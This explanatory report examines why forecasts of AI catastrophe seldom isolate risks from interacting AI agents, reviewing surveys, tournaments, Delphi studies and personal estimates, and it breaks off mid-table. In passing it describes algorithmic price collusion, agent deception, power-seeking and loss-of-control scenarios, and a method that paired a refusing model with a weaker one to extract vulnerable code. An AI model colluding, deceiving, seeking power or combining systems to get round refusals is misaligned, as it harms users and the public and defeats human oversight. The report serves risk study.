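# Why forecasters rarely publish probabilities for catastrophe from multi-agent AI dynamics

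## What a multi-agent AI catastrophe would be, and how AI catastrophe is forecast

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, with limited human direction. A multi-agent AI catastrophe is one that would not have happened without interaction among several such agents. Researchers have described several ways this could happen. Trading programs might cause a financial collapse by reacting to each other, or military systems on opposing sides might escalate a crisis faster than their commanders can follow. Very few people have published a probability for such a catastrophe.

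Forecasters have more often published probabilities for AI catastrophe as a whole, and for two of its possible causes, misalignment (an AI system pursues goals that its designers or users did not intend) and misuse (people deliberately use AI to cause harm). As with multi-agent dynamics, nobody has yet seen misalignment cause a catastrophe, and people disagree about how to define it, but forecasters have estimated the probability of such a catastrophe many times. An obstacle that hinders both forecasts equally therefore cannot explain why multi-agent forecasts are rarer.

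### Agents that pass their tests alone

Most current agents combine a large language model with software that gives it tools, a memory and a way to exchange messages with other programs, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They wrote for organisations that run several such agents at once, and their main warning is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They argue that this holds even when one organisation configures every agent. They left agents with different owners for later work, but expected coordination problems to multiply among them.

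Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, ran a small experiment that shows how this can happen. They trained one copy of a language model, GPT-3.5, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull to the left. When the two models shared a simulated road, they failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 simulations, leaving the emergency vehicle without a clear path, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Each convention works among drivers who share it, so someone testing either model alone against its own driving rules would have found no fault.

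Separate ownership makes this kind of fault harder to catch. A developer can test its own agent, but the agents it will meet belong to other companies, which may not want to provide them for joint testing. Agents can also conflict even when each does what its owner wants, because two owners may want incompatible things. Agents from different sellers may share a weakness, since many run on the same few underlying models, and one bad input can then make them all fail at once. In IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an expert imagines 100 or 200 linked agents spread over the United States, Europe and Asia, and asks who could audit them.

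### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, published the report by Hammond and colleagues in February 2025. The report's taxonomy starts from whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to cover any case in which agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. They cite a benchmark called GovSim, in which language models share a lake to fish, a pasture to graze or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models in that 2024 test kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Collusion is cooperation at somebody else's expense, typically in a market. German petrol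 stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28% in local markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude.

As AI improves, better communication and reasoning should, in their view, reduce miscoordination, but conflict and collusion could get worse because they stem from the agents' goals.

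The taxonomy also lists seven risk factors, mechanisms that can produce any of the three failures. The factors overlap, and the list is not presented as complete.

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, which invites deception and makes bargaining fail.
- Network effects: the pattern of connections among agents lets a local fault spread. One group of researchers showed that a single doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. (If the number of infected agents doubled at every step, a million would take about twenty.)
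- Selection pressures: training, competition and users' choices can favour agents with bad habits, such as aggression or deceit.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can enter feedback loops. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms did not cause the crash but did contribute to it.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss good deals, while agents that can make them may also issue threats that nobody is able to call back.
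- Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents open new lines of attack. One team paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that does not, and obtained vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, against less than 3% for either model alone.

Hammond and colleagues attach no probability to any of this. They say that developers test their systems in isolation, and that researchers need new methods of evaluation before they can tell how likely or severe the risks are. They also chose examples "at a more modest scale" than the catastrophes that earlier writers had sketched. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary from the same month, adds that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged. Reid and colleagues leave out the severity of failures as well, because it depends too heavily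 on where and how an organisation uses its agents. These works describe plenty of mechanisms but don't connect a 28% rise in petrol margins to a million deaths, so forecasters have to supply that step themselves.

### Four ways to get a probability

Every published probability of AI catastrophe is somebody's judgement, because there is no record of past cases like the one insurers use to estimate the probability of a house fire. Researchers collect these judgements in four main ways.

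The one-off survey takes the least effort. Researchers send a questionnaire to a group, such as everyone who published at certain AI conferences, and report the median or mean answer. Participants may spend only a minute on a question, don't have to explain their answers and never see what others wrote, so a survey can reach thousands of people. But the organisers usually promise anonymity and ask about dates decades away, so in practice no one goes back to check who was right.

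A Delphi study surveys experts anonymously over several rounds, letting them see the group's answers and reasons and revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, participants distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the following five years. Putting 15 points on the top level meant giving a 15% probability of catastrophe. Between rounds, participants saw histograms of everyone's answers and the written reasons. A Delphi study can measure how far experts come to agree, but not how accurate they are, because a group can settle on a wrong number. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

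Organisers of forecasting tournaments ask all participants the same questions and reward those whose probabilities prove most accurate, usually under a scoring rule that makes honest reporting the best strategy. Many recruit superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, and some also bring in specialists and ask the two groups to try to persuade each other. Organisers can score a question about next year when the year is over, but for a question about 2100 they have to use substitutes, such as rewarding participants for predicting what another panel will say.

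Anyone can register on an open forecasting platform such as Metaculus, make forecasts, and update them at any time until the question closes. Each question has resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The platform combines the forecasts into one figure and scores forecasters once the answer is known. In prediction markets, participants instead trade shares that pay out if the event occurs, and the share price serves as the probability.

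The methods also differ in who can add an outcome to be forecast. The organisers of a survey, Delphi study or tournament write the questions, so a participant who worries about interacting agents can at most mention them in a comment box. Forecasting platforms let ordinary users propose questions, but the proposer must write criteria that a stranger could apply.

### How large a catastrophe is

This literature has no standard threshold for "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things without a price, such as democratic norms. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest between superforecasters and specialists, required the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Their threshold is 800 times as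 many deaths, and financial loss alone cannot meet it.

The choice of threshold can determine whether a catastrophe has already happened. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because estimates already put the yearly damage from some AI risks above that. The stock market fall of 2010 caused a loss of $1 trillion, ten times the $100 billion threshold, but prices recovered most of it that same afternoon and nobody died, so whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on whether paper losses count.

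Every event that kills 800 million people also kills 1 million, so a catastrophe defined by the higher threshold cannot be more probable than one defined by the lower, but the definitions alone do not show how much less probable it is. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave most of the risks they considered at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues compare this with tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 and attribute the difference to the tournament's stricter definition. The definition surely explains some of the gap, but the two sets of estimates also came from different people using different methods, and the figures alone do not show how much each factor contributed.

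Time horizons cause the same problem. If the risk of catastrophe were 10% in every five-year period, the chance of avoiding one for 75 years would be 0.9^15, or about 21%, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 79%. Hardly anyone who forecasts 10% over five years means to imply 79% over 75 years. They may expect the danger to pass or safeguards to improve. Converting a forecast from one horizon to another requires knowing what the forecaster expects in the intervening years, which published forecasts seldom include.

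### Three quantities under one name

"The probability of multi-agent catastrophe" can mean three different things. Write C for the event that AI causes some catastrophe before a given date, and M for the event that it causes a multi-agent one. The first quantity is P(M), the plain probability of the event. The second is P(M | C), the probability that a multi-agent catastrophe occurs given that some AI catastrophe does. Since every multi-agent catastrophe is also an AI catastrophe, the two are linked by

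P(M | C) = P(M) / P(C).

The third is the share of total AI risk that a forecaster attributes to interaction among agents. The shares of all causes add up to 100%.

An invented example shows how P(M), P(M | C) and the multi-agent share differ. A forecaster imagines 100 possible futures. In 10 of them AI causes a catastrophe, and in 3 of those 10 the catastrophe would not have happened without interaction among agents. So P(M) is 3% and P(M | C) is 30%. Now suppose that in 2 of those 3 futures a misaligned agent was also necessary. To state a share, the forecaster has to decide which cause to assign those 2 futures to. The multi-agent share is 10% if both are assigned to misalignment, 20% if they are split evenly, and 30% if both are assigned to multi-agent dynamics. The forecaster's beliefs about the world are the same in all three cases, so researchers who define the category differently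 can report different shares even when they agree about what is likely to happen.

Forecasters can estimate P(M | C) without first settling their wide disagreement about P(C), which makes it a useful question for anyone who wants to fill the gap. One forecaster may put P(C) at 1% and another at 20%, yet both may think that 30% of AI catastrophes would need several interacting agents. Their values for P(M) would then be 0.3% and 6%, but they would give the same answer for P(M | C).

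The figures that Saeri and colleagues collected are all of the first kind, one plain probability for each risk. Eighteen of their 24 risks came out at 10% or more, which adds up to at least 180%, so the figures cannot be shares of a single total. They note that the outcomes are probably correlated, and they did not assess the joint probability, the chance that at least one of the catastrophes occurs. Without that probability, nobody can convert the figure for any one risk into a conditional probability or a share.

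## Which outcomes surveys and tournaments have asked about

Published forecasts can include multi-agent catastrophe without naming it, depending on how the question is worded, and the wording varies a good deal. An estimate of the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity has to cover every way that could happen, including through agents that interact badly. If the question asks only about *unaligned* AI, forecasters can leave out catastrophes caused by agents that all follow their owners' wishes.

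### Questions that treat AI as a single cause

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the probability that it would cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 were 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, while the AI experts' were 12% and 3%.

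Neither question separates one kind of AI failure from another. If agents running power grids and food supply chains set off a collapse that killed a billion people in five years, it would count under the first question, whatever the agents' goals had been. A war is harder to classify if military AI systems on two sides escalate a crisis until commanders launch nuclear weapons, because the tournament had a separate question about nuclear catastrophe, which superforecasters put at 4% by 2100. The deaths count only under the nuclear question if causation is defined strictly, but under both if AI is a cause whenever the war would not have happened without it. The AI figure therefore includes this kind of multi-agent catastrophe only for forecasters who used the looser definition.

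Every multi-agent AI catastrophe is also an AI catastrophe, so the probability of any AI catastrophe is an upper limit on the probability of a multi-agent one. If the institute had asked the same superforecasters about multi-agent catastrophe, with the same death toll, date and rule for causation, consistent answers could have had a median anywhere from zero to 2.13%.

The teams' written explanations show that at least some participants thought about interaction. One team listed the risk of "competing AGI systems fighting over control of the future" and killing humans as a by-product. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.) Another team also imagined AGI systems attacking each other, but expected this to slow AGI's development and so delay its arrival. A third mentioned the use of AI throughout energy, food and finance. Hadshar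 quotes no separate probability for any of these arguments. Because one team thought fighting among AI systems increased the risk and another thought it reduced it, readers can't work out from the explanations how much it affected the median forecasts.

The organisers were willing to divide other risks by cause. In a survey after the tournament, they asked separately about engineered and natural pathogens. Superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones. The organisers had kept the engineered-pathogen question out of the main tournament because their funders worried about information hazards, meaning that the answers might help somebody do harm. This documented reason for leaving out a question concerns engineered pathogens, not multi-agent AI.

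The same follow-up survey broke AI risk down further by date, asking participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The organisers evidently wanted to know how much of the disagreement came from timelines, but the answers give no information about how AI would cause extinction.

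### Wider outcomes, and an odd result when a cause has a name

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its question is broader than the tournament's because it asks for the probability that future advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A world in which AI-run companies deal mainly with each other and people have permanently lost any say in the economy could qualify even if nobody died, although it would not meet the tournament's threshold. A market crash of any size would not count under either wording unless it led to something much worse.

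The fourth survey appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses in December 2024 and analysed answers from 1,580 respondents, all of whom had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. The mean answer to the general question was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median of 5% in the 2023 survey. Across three variants of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The doubling of the median may overstate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and 10% is the next one up from 5%. The rise could reflect concern about any mechanism, or a general feeling that AI is moving fast.

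AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used questions nearly identical to those in the 2022 survey. Fixed wording allows comparison between years. It probably also makes the organisers slow to add a category that hardly anyone discussed when they wrote the questions, though AI Impacts has not given this as a reason.

One variant in the 2023 survey named a cause. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of the 2,778 participants estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%, against 5% among those asked about AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so the narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one. The most likely explanation for the higher median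 is that people imagine a danger more vividly once someone has named it, although different people answered the two variants and round numbers may again exaggerate the gap.

If that is right, estimates of the total probability of AI catastrophe may not account for multi-agent catastrophe, even though the question covers it by definition. A respondent who spends a minute on the question may think only of a rogue superintelligence and a terrorist using a chatbot, and write down 5% without adding anything for multi-agent catastrophe.

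*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) later asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question, using the AI Impacts wording. The researchers warn that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably echo published polls of experts. Because the question groups all causes together, the answers also add little evidence about any one of them.

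### A definition that organisers narrowed

In a follow-up to its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and others sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Weeks of argument hardly changed either median. The project also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. According to the institute's report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, resolving one of the best short-term cruxes would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

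The participants' definition of existential catastrophe covered human extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The organisers had first wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which also includes an unrecoverable dystopia. After interviews with experts, they struggled to write satisfactory resolution criteria for dystopia and left it out, and their more worried advisers thought the narrower definition still covered enough of the danger. This difficulty is a second documented reason for dropping an outcome. It was not specific to multi-agent dynamics, but it may affect them more than most causes of catastrophe, because several multi-agent scenarios end with a population that survives but has lost control of its affairs.

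The two groups gave much closer forecasts when asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within the next thousand years. The median was 30% among sceptics and 40% among the concerned. This question covered a longer period and more outcomes, so the sceptics' increase from 0.12% to 30% doesn't show how likely they think slow harms are. It does suggest that people who dismiss a sudden AI catastrophe this century may take other kinds quite seriously when asked about them.

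### Splits by pace of progress and by place of harm

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and dealt with major risks. Panelists again considered the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, this time in two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these median forecasts by experts for a catastrophe from AI:

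| Pace of AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for the two later dates, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. In their explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. That would apply to interacting agents, but it isn't specific to them.

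The LEAP question is about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", and the word "directly" could matter because multi-agent harms often lead to deaths by first disrupting human institutions. For example, agents might bring down a payment system, causing shortages that topple a government and lead to deadly fighting. A forecaster could fairly say that AI did not directly cause those deaths. Forecasters who took the word that way would have left part of the multi-agent risk out of their estimates, which would then no longer be an upper bound on that risk.

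Experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median was 15% in the rapid future. The institute calculated the ratio of AI risk to total risk for each expert. The median ratio was 67% in the rapid future and about 30% in the slow one. Experts with high ratios argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without AI. The nuclear war above raises the same sorting problem. Experts who disagreed treated the other dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

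LEAP came closest to dividing AI harm by type in a question about a smaller event. Panelists estimated the chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted weapons. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or deliberate weaponisation of AI.

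Most of these categories describe where the harm would occur or what form it would take, and a multi-agent accident could fall under several. A continent-wide blackout would count as an infrastructure error even if it happened because the agents balancing two regional power grids misread each other, and a battle would count as a military event even if it began with opposing drones provoking each other. A forecaster could assign high probabilities to both without considering whether the harm depended on interaction between AI systems. An event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills some 16 million times as many people as one that kills 50, so even a complete breakdown of the smaller event by cause would not establish the breakdown for the larger one.

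In the rest of that round, panelists forecast narrower outcomes: how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime, how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system. The first two use figures that the FBI and the Economist Intelligence Unit already publish. The previous round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), included questions about AI's effects on how people solve problems and form relationships. LEAP's organisers are therefore willing to ask specific and unusual questions, and a general preference for broad totals does not explain why they have not asked about interacting agents.

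Panelists answered the ninth round before a series of publicised incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers afterwards, between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian article on the results, reports that 30.4% found it very plausible, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Most respondents saw larger dangers in how people use AI and in the effects of its spread through society. The plausibility ratings are not probabilities, and they concern a self-improving system rather than interactions between several systems.

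### Metaculus and the meaning of "failure"

Metaculus users have estimated the probability of the same death toll as the tournament's participants did. In the figures that Hadshar listed alongside the 2022 tournament results, they gave a 3.99% chance that a catastrophe caused by "an artificial intelligence failure-mode" will reduce the human population by more than 10% by 2100, and a 1.9% chance that one will reduce it by more than 95%. The first figure is between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts.

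It is unclear what counts as a failure mode of AI. An agent that pursues the wrong goal or crashes has failed. But a set of agents may each work as its maker said it would and still ruin their owners together, as when two pricing programs undercut each other until both owners go bankrupt. Forecasters might disagree about whether that is a failure of the AI systems or of the market. The total probably includes most multi-agent catastrophes, though it may leave out some borderline cases like this one.

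### A survey that divided AI catastrophe into scenarios

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and published the results in 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it, with a sixth option for any other cause. In the notation used earlier, each answer is a conditional probability given C.

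The five scenarios were as follows:

- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Influence-seeking AI: developers accidentally train multiple AIs to seek influence, and these fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AIs pursue what is simple to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
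- War: humans fight a war that developments in AI have made worse.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other scenarios". Some respondents described their other scenarios in comments, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett note that most of these had not been written up publicly.

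There is no basis for attributing that 20% to multi-agent catastrophe. The comments could describe anything, and the residual option also attracts people who doubt that five scenarios can cover every possibility. Multi-agent catastrophe could also fall under the other options. The second scenario explicitly involves multiple AIs, and a respondent might expect them to fail because of one another. In the war scenario, rival military systems might have made the war worse. Multi-agent catastrophe could therefore be spread across three or four of the six options, and respondents who never thought of it could have left part of it out of their answers.

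Respondents were also unsure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). Most thought at least one scenario was very unlikely, but they disagreed about which one. So the similar medians reflect conflicting opinions, not a shared belief that the scenarios are equally likely.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett say they chose the five scenarios because these had been the most prominent in earlier discussions. That rule favored misalignment scenarios. Three of the five involve AI systems with goals that people did not intend, and the median respondent gave those three a combined 50%. Scenarios in which many systems interact had fewer well-known descriptions in 2020, and when Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published their results, they described Andrew Critch's story of one as recent. Choosing by prominence is circular,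 since a scenario that surveys omit is less likely to become prominent. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett seem to have recognized this, because their main recommendation was more work on scenarios that had received little scrutiny.

### Personal estimates name misalignment

Most individuals who publish a probability specify a cause, nearly always an AI system that departs from its makers' intentions. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. His term "existential catastrophe" covers human extinction and other ways of destroying humanity's long-term potential, so a permanent loss of human control could count. But the estimate is limited to unaligned systems. A catastrophe among agents that obeyed their owners, but whose owners were in conflict, would belong elsewhere in Ord's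 total of 1 in 6 for all risks.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on power-seeking AI, reached his estimate by multiplication. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position, and gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
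2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. Building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but look attractive anyway (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that have a high impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 13.5%. Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 5%, which implies a roughly 37% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would escalate to the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

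Carlsmith allows AI systems to do the trillion dollars of damage "collectively", so a catastrophe that required many power-seeking agents would count. But his fourth step attributes the systems' behavior to problems with their objectives, which excludes catastrophes that result only from how systems interact. The stock market crash of 2010 roughly reached his threshold in paper losses, but trading programs that follow their instructions too quickly are not seeking power, so his 5% estimate would not cover even a far worse crash of the same kind.

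Other estimates that Hadshar lists share this focus. The Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, gave figures that imply a 5.8% chance by 2070 that humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future through "loss of control of AGI". An earlier survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the chance of extinction from "superintelligent AI" by 2100 at 5%. James Fodor's estimate for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 is 0.0005%, 20,000 times lower than Ord's for the same cause and about the same date. Fodor and Ord both published estimates despite the size of this disagreement, so uncertainty alone can't explain what discourages people from forecasting multi-agent catastrophe.

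### Critch's figure for an automated economy

Among individuals, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has come closest to publishing a probability for catastrophe from multi-agent AI dynamics. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* (2024), he put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%. This is the sum of a 35% chance that humanity dies out because it loses control of one of the first AGI systems and a 50% chance that it dies out later because it gradually hands control of the Earth to AI.

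He calls the second process "industrial dehumanization". Companies automate mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and the other industries that machines need, until these industries can sustain one another without people. Industries that serve only humans, such as farming and health care, shrink. People eventually die from pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or some mixture of these. Critch expects most of this probability to fall in the 2030s, in the sense that the outcome becomes unavoidable then, and the last deaths to come between 2040 and 2050. He puts the portion for the 2030s at 80% of the 50%, which is 40%. (In a reply to a reader he quotes the same passage with 44%, which doesn't follow from the other two numbers.)

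Critch's two probabilities add up to 85% because he made them mutually exclusive. When a reader asked about cases that involve both, he answered that he counts extinction by way of an automated economy under the 35% if it results from losing control of an AI system. The 50% covers only futures in which no such loss of control comes first. Industrial dehumanization therefore makes up 50/85, or about 59%, of his total. If he had counted the mixed cases under industrial dehumanization instead, its share would be higher and the total would still be 85%.

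Most of Critch's 50% may meet the working definition of multi-agent catastrophe, but he does not make that judgement himself. He describes the process as "multipolar", which means that many powerful actors drive it and no single system takes over. An economy consists largely of exchange between firms, so if AI systems run the firms, the outcome plausibly requires them to interact. But Critch emphasizes human choices. He expects between 1% and 10% of humans to accept the replacement of humanity, or not to care enough to prevent it, and he says that the AI systems may well be doing just what these people want. He does not consider whether the same thing would happen if the AI systems did not interact.

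One reader argued that any AI capable of running the whole economy could kill everyone much faster, by design or by accident, so the slow scenario would never finish. Critch agreed about extinctions that finish within a decade but replied that his 50% mostly concerns later ones. Another reader pointed out that the people with most economic and political power would strongly oppose human extinction, which suggests that they would act once they saw it coming. These are good reasons to doubt a figure as high as 50%, but it is still possible to put a number on such an outcome, as Critch did in a few sentences.

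Critch also suggests a possible explanation for the gap. He says he concluded around 2016 that multipolar risks would receive even less attention than risks from a single system, because they are harder to "operationalize", or make definite enough to work on. He was writing about research in general, not forecasting, but this is a forecaster's own account of why the outcome attracts so little work. Critch has continued to describe ways AI could kill everyone. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) present such scenarios as possibilities to avoid, hoping to build public support for prevention.

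### Where the outcome ends up

The main forecasts compare as follows. The last column gives the place where a multi-agent catastrophe would most naturally fall.

| Forecast | Who and when | Outcome | How it divides AI risk | Result | Place of multi-agent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 80 superforecasters, 89 experts; 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | By date and severity | 2.13% (superforecasters), 12% (AI experts) | Inside the total |
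| Adversarial collaboration | 22 participants; after the 2022 tournament | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI by 2100 | No division by cause in the headline figure | 0.12% (sceptics), 20% (concerned) | Inside the total, unless people survive in a dystopia |
| LEAP, catastrophe | Experts, superforecasters and public; May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | By pace of progress | 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid), experts | Inside the total, if the harm is direct enough |
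| LEAP, smaller event | The same panel | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | By expected source of harm | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) | Spread over infrastructure, cyber and military events |
| AI Impacts survey | 1,580 researchers; December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | By variants of one question | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Inside the total |
| Metaculus | Platform users; 2022 | AI failure mode kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | By severity | 3.99% | Probably inside the total |
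| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | 75 researchers; August 2020 | Cause of an AI catastrophe, given that one has occurred | Five scenarios and "other" | Medians of 10–12.5% each, 20% for "other" | Spread over several scenarios and "other" |
| Ord | One person; 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | Misalignment only | 10% | Included only if the AI is misaligned |
| Carlsmith | One person; forecast for 2070 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | Misalignment only | 5% | Included only if agents seek power |
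| Critch | One person; 2024 | Extinction through an automated economy by 2050 | After removing cases of lost control | 50% | Probably most of this figure |

Forecasters have seldom excluded multi-agent catastrophe outright, but they have rarely estimated it separately. Most of the large surveys and tournaments include it in a total, and it could account for nearly all of that total or none of it. Critch's 50% comes close to a separate estimate, and the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues goes further by listing multi-agent risks among the 24 that its experts rated.

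The tournament, LEAP's catastrophe forecasts and the main AI Impacts question give no separate figure for interacting agents, but they give none for misalignment either. Their organisers wanted a total, so the omission needs no special explanation. The two causes are treated differently when somebody picks out a mechanism, and an explanation of the gap has to account for those choices. Ord, Carlsmith, Fodor and the Future Fund all picked misalignment or loss of control, AI Impacts wrote a variant about losing control, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett gave misalignment three of their five scenarios.

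## The 2025 Delphi study that included multi-agent risks

Saeri and colleagues asked the Delphi experts about multi-agent risks because they took their list of risks from the AI Risk Repository, a database whose compilers had found 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 types. The compilers aimed to collect everything in print, so the list included multi-agent risks even though few people discuss them, along with fraud, toxic content and the welfare of AI systems. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had instead picked the scenarios that people already discussed most.

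The experts read a short description of each type of risk. The one for multi-agent risks listed two sources: the agents' incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and the structure of the system, which can create cascading failures, selection pressures, new security weaknesses and a lack of shared information and trust. This is close to the taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues, but without miscoordination. The description doesn't include a causal test like the one in this report's working definition, which requires that the catastrophe would not have happened without interaction between agents, so each expert had to decide how large a role interaction must play in causing a harm for that harm to count.

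### Who answered, and what they saw

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The organisers invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the 272 came through a public sign-up form and professional networks.

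Each expert marked the risks they knew about and rated the probability of harm only for those. Multi-agent risks were the ninth most common choice of the 24, marked by 109 people (40.1%), compared with 125 for misalignment and 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. Participants could claim expertise with one click, so the 109 are not necessarily specialists in interacting agents, but they still gave probabilities when asked. Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be unusually worried about the risks they have chosen to study, which could raise the estimates for all 24.

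Between rounds, the experts saw one another's comments along with summaries written by a language model. The survey software filled in each person's earlier answers, which stayed the same unless the person changed them. In all, 214 people finished the three rounds. Saeri and colleagues set a numerical test of consensus for other parts of the survey, such as who is responsible for each risk, but not for the probabilities of harm. They report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

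MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that ran the study, reproduces the question on a public dashboard, together with the scale over which experts spread their 100 points. The scale defined the five levels for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | A brief local disruption at most |
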